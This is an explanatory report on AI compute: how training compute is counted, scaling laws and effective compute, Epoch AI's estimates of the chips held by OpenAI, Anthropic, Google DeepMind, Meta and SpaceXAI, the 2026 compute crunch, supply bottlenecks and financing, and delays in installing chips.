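# Chips or algorithms: what decides which AI developer leads

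## What compute is and how it becomes a model

Artificial intelligence models such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are made by doing a very large amount of arithmetic. Developers do this arithmetic on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. "Compute" is the amount of calculation that a developer can do, or has done, with its chips. Developers can generally make a better model by using more compute or better algorithms. Algorithms are the methods that turn calculation into a model, and a better one can reach the same result with less arithmetic.

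OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind compete for a limited supply of chips. Chinese developers want the same chips, but the United States restricts what they can buy. People disagree about how much of a developer's success comes from its chips and how much from its methods. The answer matters to investors who pay for data centres and to governments that hope to slow a rival down.

### Chips and the arithmetic they do

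An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. It carries out thousands of multiplications and additions at once, while a conventional processor works through varied instructions a few at a time. This suits AI models because running them consists mostly of multiplication and addition. Nvidia sells the best-known accelerators, which are called graphics processing units, or GPUs, because their main job was once drawing video games. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon has one named Trainium. Chips are of little use without networking and storage, which Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* counts as part of compute capacity along with processing power.

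The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training compute is measured in total FLOP, and chip speed in FLOP per second. To add up chips of different makes and ages, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which uses a fast but imprecise number format. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, gives its estimates in this unit, with the caveat that actual performance may vary. Because delays in getting data can hold back a chip that is fast at arithmetic, Epoch AI published a separate index in November 2026 for chips that run finished models, which includes memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed.

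### From chips to a trained model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a huge formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. It works on tokens, short pieces of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's unusually detailed account of how it built one family of models, reports an average of about four characters per token in English.

Training starts from random parameters and repeats one cycle. In the forward pass, the network takes in a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The training software compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and computes an error score, the loss, which is high when the network gave the right token a low probability. The backward pass then works out which way a small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, and the software shifts each parameter slightly in that direction.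 After trillions of tokens, the network predicts text well and has acquired a good deal of knowledge. Developers call this stage pre-training. In a second stage, post-training, they tune the model to follow instructions and strengthen particular skills such as coding.

A simple rule gives the compute that all this takes. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, another 4. Therefore:

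training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this count, which has since become standard. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reports a similar figure, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

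The rule is an approximation that leaves out some work that grows with the length of text the model handles at once, usually a small share of the total. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, send each token through only a few parts of the network. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that only those parts count for these models.

If a developer keeps its parameter count secret, analysts can instead estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed per chip and the utilisation (the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic). The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines for the EU's AI Act, which uses training compute as one test of which models pose a systemic risk. Meta's figures show how the two methods connect. The company used up to 16,384 H100s, each delivering roughly 400 trillion useful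 FLOP per second, about two-fifths of its peak. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes 67 days of uninterrupted running.

### Experiments and inference

The final training run, which produces the released model, comes after many smaller ones. Meta, for instance, trained models with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters to learn which combination of model size and data gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget. Meta extrapolated from these to a flagship of 402 billion parameters and settled on 405 billion. The largest experiment used about 10^22 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of what the final run used.

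A single experiment may use little compute, but developers run a great many, and the usual figures for training compute leave most of them out. The European Commission asks providers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples they later discard, but does not ask them to count exploratory research that only informs the researchers. Two developers can therefore report the same training compute after using very different amounts for research.

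Inference means running a finished model, for customers or inside the company. It needs only the forward pass, so each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, or 800 billion FLOP for the 400-billion-parameter model. After 45 trillion tokens, inference has used as much arithmetic as the training run, and a popular model can process that many. Experiments, training and inference can all run on the same kinds of chips, so a developer that is short of chips has to choose among the three.

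### What more compute buys

Developers are willing to spend so much on a single run because the result is, to a degree, predictable. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss falls as a power law in compute, provided that the developer increases model size and data together. Their exponent was about 0.05:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

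Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* gives this 11% reduction as the rule of thumb. A hundred times the compute cuts the loss by 21%. Each tenfold increase brings the same proportional improvement, whatever the starting point, which is what people mean when they say that performance rises with the logarithm of compute. Progress therefore becomes more expensive for anyone who pays for chips, because each step of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last. Ratios also matter more than absolute amounts, so a developer with twice its rival's compute has the same predicted advantage whether the two are large or small.

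These "scaling laws" are regularities in data, and nobody has derived them from first principles in a form that determines the numbers for every model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the law with an added constant, below which the loss cannot fall, and treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between settings.

Customers also don't care about loss itself, and it is hard to say what an 11% reduction means for a model's ability to write software. When Meta planned Llama 3, it addressed this by first relating compute to the loss on the correct answers of a benchmark (a standard test for models), and then relating that loss to the share of questions the model gets right. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast spanned four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. That forecast applied to one developer's own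 methods. Epoch AI finds that benchmark scores are less predictable from compute when models differ in data and training, as rivals' models do, although the two remain correlated.

### Effective compute

Researchers put chips and methods on one scale by using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a developer now has four times as many chips, of the same type and running for the same time, and has also found methods that reach a given performance with a third of the calculation. Its effective compute is then 4 × 3 = 12 times what it was. By the scaling law, its next model should be about as good as one made with the old methods and twelve times the original number of chips. The efficiency factor, three in this case, is the compute-equivalent gain of the new methods.

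The idea is convenient, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that major AI labs have adopted it in their planning. But it simplifies in ways that matter for competition. *GATE* points out that new algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they extend what the best models can do. If so, they would help followers catch up more than they help leaders pull away. The gain may also depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that past improvements produced much larger gains at large compute budgets than at small ones, so a developer with little compute may not get the "three times the efficiency" that a larger one does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from test scores, assumes that scale makes no difference because it lacks enough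 data to check.

### What it means to lead

People often disagree about who leads in AI because they measure different things. One measure is how well a developer's best model does on broad tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 162.5 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7. The top score has lately risen by 14 points a year, so that gap equals about three weeks of progress and is well within the margin of error. The lead had changed six times in the previous two years, among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Other indexes also show the top developers close together. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 equal in September 2026.

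A developer can also lead by being the first to reach a particular ability. Launch announcements emphasize such results. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Being first in one ability may be a poor guide to a model's other abilities.

Investors are more likely to look at revenue. Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). By late November, Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, gave the two companies equal model scores but put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Revenue affects compute because it pays for chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase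 commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. But a company can sell more than its rivals without having a better model. From here on, "leading" means having the best model on broad tests, unless stated otherwise.

### When there are no spare chips

Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the world had plenty of chip-making capacity that AI developers weren't using. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. A developer that wanted more compute could generally buy it.

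By 2026 this had changed. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that several leading labs feared they had spent too little on compute, and Epoch AI noted that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30%. Journalists call this a "compute crunch", as in 404 Media's *The AI Compute Crunch Is Here (and It's Affecting the Entire Economy)*.

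A compute crunch can be mild or severe, so this report uses its own, narrower term, compute saturation, for the condition in which nearly all usable chips are committed. A developer then gains mainly by using its own chips better, outbidding others or waiting for new supply. Compute can be saturated even when the leading developers hold only some of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. Other users keep much of the rest busy, for example to recommend posts on social media, and a developer can bid for those chips. It can also bid for a rival's chips. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI.

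### Progress and the lead

Arguments about chips and algorithms tend to confuse what drives AI progress as a whole with what puts one developer ahead of another.

The factors that drive AI progress can differ from those that decide which developer leads. If every developer got four times the chips in a year and made its methods three times as efficient, each would have twelve times the effective compute and much better models, but the ranking would stay the same. Chips and algorithms would both have driven progress without giving anyone a lead. If two developers had equal numbers of chips and one found a method that multiplied its effective compute by a further 1.5 and kept it secret, that method would explain the whole difference between them, even though its effect is small next to the twelvefold gain. Chips could likewise decide the lead if two developers knew all the same methods and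 one had signed a larger contract with a supplier.

Evidence on progress therefore comes mainly from comparing models of different years, and evidence on the lead from comparing developers at the same date.

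## How many chips there are, who uses them and what limits new supply

AI developers rarely publish how many chips they have, so outsiders infer it from what companies do disclose, mainly their data centres' electrical capacity and their spending on computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group did this for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's frontier AI division) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX acquired).

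### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI has disclosed the most. Its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures most likely refer to the peak power draw of the computing equipment alone, excluding cooling and the building's other loads.

The number of chips a gigawatt can run depends on how much power each chip draws. An Nvidia H100 draws about 1,450 watts, counting its share of the surrounding servers and network equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but can do 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. OpenAI's 1.9 GW could therefore have powered either 1.3 million H100s or enough GB200s to do as much 8-bit arithmetic as 2.3 million H100s.

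The answer therefore depends on the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the mix OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling, allowing up to two quarters for installation. This is plausible because OpenAI used Nvidia chips almost exclusively through 2025 and mostly rents them for several years at a time, so older chips stay in its fleet.

Several of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI picks a value for each one at random from a plausible range, does the calculation, and repeats this many times (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). The median result for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and 90% of the results fall between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

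A second method starts from money. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These are totals for whole years, so Epoch AI estimates how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year and divides that by the rental price of a chip. The same approach gives the estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2024:

$3.58 billion a year ÷ ($1.95 an hour × 8,760 hours a year) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

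For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the spending method gives 1.64 million, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two methods use mostly different data, so their agreement is reassuring. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 and the spending method gives 506,000. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions.

### The five largest developers

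Here are Epoch AI's median estimates for all five developers, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | A guessed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
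| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | A guessed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Known data centres |

The figure for Anthropic, 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor with an interest in making the number look small, sent to its investors. But other evidence points to a similar size. A campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held Trainium chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and Google TPUs elsewhere.

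Anthropic's spending fits less well. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, although according to the memo it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip because it uses so many Trainiums and TPUs.

Outsiders know fairly well how many chips Google and Meta have, but not how the companies divide them. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of them were running. Google has disclosed that about half of its AI computing serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall, which is equivalent to 1.58 million of the running H100-equivalents. Meta's AI lab shares the company's chips with the systems that choose posts and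 advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that the lab uses about half of them, but says this figure is rough.

These ranges are too wide to show whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute at the end of 2025. But according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in 2025, Meta's lab was probably not first, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

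Epoch AI's totals for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in what they count. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total, and including them might raise it by up to a quarter. Anthropic's total does include the chips on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft run its models, because Anthropic pays for them. Those chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

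Epoch AI's full estimates stop at the end of 2025, but spending gives some idea of what has happened since. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If OpenAI spreads its $50 billion evenly, at $12.5 billion a quarter, Anthropic has gone from about two-fifths of OpenAI's spending to about four-fifths in a year.

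*The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion in 2026 on training and running their models. Judging by OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's latest quarter, they will probably spend a good deal more.

Spending is a less reliable guide to how many chips a developer has in 2026 than in earlier years, because prices have risen. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, nearly as much as OpenAI spent on cloud computing in all of 2025. Power forecasts avoid this problem. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. With newer chips, that would mean about four times as much compute as a year earlier.

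A direct estimate puts SpaceXAI at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, excluding the chips Anthropic rents. SpaceX has since agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs to Google from October, but it is still expanding Colossus 2.

### The world's chips, and who owns them

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that customers have received, including some not yet installed. If installation takes one quarter, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running at the end of the year, or about 12 million if it takes two.

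The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million. The 51% is too high because, if installation takes two quarters, Google and Meta also had fewer chips running. That lowers the five-developer total to about 5.7 million, or 47% of 12 million. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute therefore holds either way, but only narrowly if installation takes two quarters. Smaller developers and companies that run freely available models used some of the rest. Other chips generated images and video, supported research in biology and robotics, or ran recommendation systems.

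Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Google owns more than any other company, but it rents many of them to outside customers, including Anthropic, which competes with Google's own lab, DeepMind. Counting owned chips would therefore put Google far ahead of OpenAI, even though DeepMind may have had less compute to work with than OpenAI did. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

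Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If the 2.5-fold pace holds through 2026, chipmakers will have sold more than 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter, equal to a tenth of what the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

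Peak arithmetic speed may understate this growth. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's separate index for running finished models, while ordinary 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Whether the market is saturated

The leading developers' share of the chips doesn't show whether the market is saturated, because others may be using the rest. Chip rental prices are a better sign, and their 30% rise by May 2026 is what one would expect if developers had to outbid other users.

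Other signs of scarcity appeared in the first half of the year. Kim describes heavy users of AI models who reached their limits after a few prompts and planned their workdays around when the limits reset. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the hyperscalers expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. Demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

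Chip rental prices began to fall in the autumn. Parekh collected the evidence at the end of November, mostly from the research firm SemiAnalysis and an index of actual rental deals. The rent for Nvidia's B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October, and that for the older H200 had fallen 16% since early November. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what large customers were already paying. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s.

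The market seems to be easing from a very high level. SpaceX is offering the H200s that Anthropic is giving up for about $5 an hour. In August 2025, an H200 cost about $1.60 an hour on a long contract. Contract lengths differ, so the two prices aren't strictly comparable, but a threefold difference is hard to explain by contract length alone. Rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, have fallen recently but were still 48% higher in late November than in late August. Anthropic's spending on compute is also still growing, about fourfold a year.

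Existing compute was therefore probably fully used for most of 2026. By the end of November, a developer with enough money could again find tens of thousands of older chips to rent from early 2027.

### How long the leaders can outgrow the market

As long as the leading developers use only part of the world's chips, they can grow faster than chip production by taking a larger share. Epoch AI illustrates how long this could last. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute, close to their actual position at the end of 2025. Their compute grows fourfold each year while the world's grows threefold. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 every year:

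share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

Their share of the world's chips would double to 40% after about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. Before the end of the sixth year they would be using every chip in the world, and their compute could then grow no faster than the world's stock.

The result depends heavily on the gap between two uncertain growth rates. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, the two developers' share would double in about a year and a half. If the developers' growth slowed to threefold a year and the world's stock also grew threefold, their share would not rise. The example also leaves out their rivals. If all five large developers together started with 40% of the world's stock and grew fourfold a year, they would hold all of it in a little over three years.

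After that, quadrupling compute every year would require producing far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that annual investment in AI data centres and equipment would have to more than double each year, even allowing for better chips. This investment was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI begins to speed up the economy as a whole.

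### Factories, packaging and memory

A finished accelerator has three main parts, and each can run short separately. The logic die is the processor, which does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Advanced packaging joins the two closely enough for data to move between them at high speed. The leading version is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which also makes most advanced logic dies. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all need these inputs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components data explains how the group estimates the share of world capacity each company uses.

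Logic dies, the parts of a chip that do the computing, did not limit AI chip production in 2025, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That may change as orders grow. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing plant takes about two years. The machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the manufacturer then has to install them and reduce the number of faulty chips. A new leading-edge plant takes four to five years, including about three years of construction at TSMC's site in Arizona, and permits and preparation can add more.

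Packaging was one of the two bottlenecks in accelerator production in 2025. While it remains a bottleneck, making more logic dies doesn't produce more accelerators. Epoch AI doesn't give a separate lead time for packaging plants.

**High-bandwidth memory** was the other bottleneck in 2025, and memory remained scarce in late 2026. Micron, one of the main producers of memory chips, has already committed more than 75% of its shipments for its 2027 financial year. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Micron's managers can't yet see when supply and demand will balance. Micron's quarterly revenue had risen 379% in a year. Memory makers also need advanced factories, so they too probably need about two years to upgrade a plant and four to five to build one.

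The parts that connect chips to one another are also selling out. Coherent, which makes optical components for data centres, has sold nearly all of its 2027 output, and customers are reserving output for 2028.

### Power and buildings

A finished chip can't be used without a building that has enough electricity and cooling. A data centre needs about twice as much power as its chips draw at full load, because its servers, networks and cooling also use power.

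At times this has been a tighter limit than chips. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* collects statements by company leaders about it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in October 2025 that chips could sit in storage because the company lacked finished buildings to plug them into. In February 2026, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, listed power, land and supply chains among his main worries.

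A data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips normally takes one to two years to build. Epoch AI estimates two to three years for the largest sites and the power plants they need. But xAI finished the first part of Colossus in 122 days, while Meta expects its Hyperion site, with more than 1.5 GW, to take four to five years. Developers can bring a large site into use one building at a time, or use several sites at once. Anthropic's supplier Fluidstack is using five sites with a combined capacity of 1.43 GW. Each already had some of the things that are slow to obtain, such as a grid connection or permits.

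### Why larger projects take longer

Epoch AI argues that these delays add up as developers grow, because a larger budget runs into slower parts of the supply chain. Its estimates compare how much compute a developer wants to buy with the time it has to wait:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| GPUs of its own | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
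| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Overall, the wait grows by about a year each time the investment grows tenfold.

Epoch AI thinks investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see whether the resulting models make money, and only then decide on the next one. This makes long waits more harmful, because each decision has to wait for the previous project, and each project takes longer than the last.

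Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which in mid-2025 had more than $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth around 2030. With the longer lead times, it would reach that amount in about 2035.

There are reasons to expect a smaller delay. Colossus shows that builders can work much faster than usual when they have to. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Better ways to predict a model's earnings would also let investors commit earlier.

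So far, OpenAI hasn't slowed down. It plans to triple its compute spending in 2026, well above the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI started from. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 GW from Amazon, so at least some buyers commit far ahead. The table's estimate for rented GPUs now looks too optimistic. Renting took almost no time when clouds had spare chips, but in early 2026 they no longer did. The growth of new capacity worldwide may also be slowing further, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence isn't statistically significant.

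### Money

Developers also have to pay for all this long before it earns anything. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how Anthropic did so. In November 2025, Anthropic said it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified almost that much debt behind the plan: $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google TPUs and $15.2 billion for the five Fluidstack data centres.

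Anthropic leases the TPUs for five years from a separate company that exists only to buy them and lease them out. That company, rather than Anthropic, borrows the money for the chips from investors, and it uses the lease payments to repay them. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover money from the chips. Broadcom, which profits from each TPU sold, has also promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

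The lenders charge 8.5% interest on the other $4.5 billion, which has no such promise, and 5.75% on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports. Broadcom's promise is worth at most the difference of 2.75 percentage points, because the lenders without it are also last in line for repayment, which raises their rate too. For the data centres, Google has agreed to step in if Fluidstack fails to pay its rent.

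Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' growth. Much of the existing debt dates from before the jump in Anthropic's revenue, so developers should find it easier to borrow now.

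But the case also shows how much lenders rely on suppliers. Only the $4.5 billion, about 9% of the total, had no support from Broadcom or Google. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same approach for more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. At the first deal's price, the chips alone would cost roughly $700 billion. Broadcom has limited its possible loss on the first deal to $29 billion, and it is far from clear that the company could credibly promise twenty times as much.

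By November 2026, investors had become more cautious and were asking whether companies that buy chips and rent them to AI developers could finance their contracts and still make a profit. Duprey reports that Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in a month. CoreWeave, one of these rental companies, lost $709 million in a quarter, and the net debt of IREN, a similar company, reached $4.43 billion. On one day in late November, CoreWeave and its competitor Nebius each lost 11% of their market value.

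These reports are consistent with Epoch AI's finding because they concern different borrowers. CoreWeave and IREN have large debts and depend on a few customers, while Anthropic's revenue is growing fast and Google or Broadcom backs most of its loans. Falling share prices don't prove that lenders are refusing to lend, and there is no sign yet that a leading developer has had to cancel chip orders for lack of money. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so expensive credit could still affect them by forcing the companies that build for them to build less or charge more.

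### Altman's warning of a chip surplus

On 16 November 2026, at an event held by the news company Semafor, Altman suggested that chipmakers might instead end up making too many chips. Many companies now make AI chips, Altman said in remarks that Duprey quotes, and they make plans with their own suppliers "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), a Chinese news report on the remarks, gives more of the reasoning. The industry long had essentially one chip supplier, so manufacturers could ask companies like OpenAI how much they expected to need and plan accordingly. With several suppliers, each can plan to meet the same demand. If OpenAI wants a million chips and three suppliers each expect to sell it a million, the industry may prepare to make three million.

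Chip production is set to rise. Parekh cites a June estimate by the bank JPMorgan that shipments of new AI chips will grow from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. New US rules that stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres may leave more of them for American customers.

Suppliers still describe a shortage. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, says demand exceeds supply, and Micron and Coherent have sold much of their future output. But full order books are weak evidence against Altman's view, because double-counted demand would fill them too. Rental prices are better evidence because they reflect chips that customers are paying to use now. These prices have fallen since the autumn but remain high, which fits a possible surplus in 2027 better than one that has already begun.

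Altman is also one of the largest buyers of chips and would benefit if suppliers lowered their prices. The warning was only about shorter periods in which supply and demand don't match, and Altman expects demand for compute to keep growing in the long run. Altman also said OpenAI has a limited number of data centres to put chips in. If chipmakers produce more chips than the available data centres can power, chips will become cheaper, but developers won't necessarily have more compute. Developers that already have sites with electricity would have the advantage.

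## How long it takes to turn delivered chips into a trained model

A chip may not do useful work until months after the customer receives it. Someone has to assemble it into a server, install the server in a building with enough power and cooling, connect it to thousands of others and find the faulty parts. Once training starts, the chips usually run at less than half of their peak speed. Two developers with the same number of chips can therefore get very different amounts of compute.

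### Installation

Epoch AI finds little detailed evidence on how long installation takes. The most useful figure comes from CoreWeave, the chip rental company, which reported about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Server assembly can add time, because a chipmaker may record a sale when it ships the chips to the company that builds the servers. Epoch AI therefore allows for a total delay of six weeks to six months.

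Delays in installing chips put a developer further behind when compute is growing fast. Suppose two developers receive the same chips on the same dates and both quadruple their compute every year, but one takes three months longer to install them. The faster developer will always have about 1.4 times as much compute running (4^(3/12)).

A new chip generation can make the wait longer. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed the use of many of Nvidia's first GB200 systems for months after cloud companies received them. Epoch AI knows of no similar problem with the GB300 that followed.

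### Buildings, power and cooling

Installation is quick only if a building is ready. xAI needed only 122 days for the first part of Colossus 1, in Memphis, but it started with the shell of an existing factory. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, gives about two years as the industry benchmark for a 100-megawatt data centre on empty land.

Most of the 122 days went into the building and its equipment. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on large computers, cites Nvidia's statement that only 19 days passed between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the stages from satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings:

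| Date | Stage | H100-equivalents running |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | Construction starts | 0 |
| 11 August 2024 | First chips online | 25,000 |
| 2 September 2024 | First 100,000 chips online | 100,000 |
| 17 February 2025 | Second 100,000 chips online | 200,000 |
| 22 July 2025 | xAI adds 30,000 Blackwell chips | 276,000 |
| 17 September 2025 | xAI is replacing the cooling equipment | 209,000 |
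| 7 November 2025 | Full capacity returns | 276,000 |

Power was a serious obstacle. In July 2024 xAI's site had only 8 MW, and its substation could supply at most 50 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the first 100,000 chips and their servers needed 139 MW. xAI brought in portable gas generators to make up the difference. It also installed large batteries to smooth the site's power use, which can swing sharply when thousands of chips start and pause together.

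Installed chips can become unavailable again, as happened at xAI's site in autumn 2025. The company was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and a third substation wasn't yet connected. Epoch AI estimates that this took about a quarter of the site's capacity out of use for roughly seven weeks.

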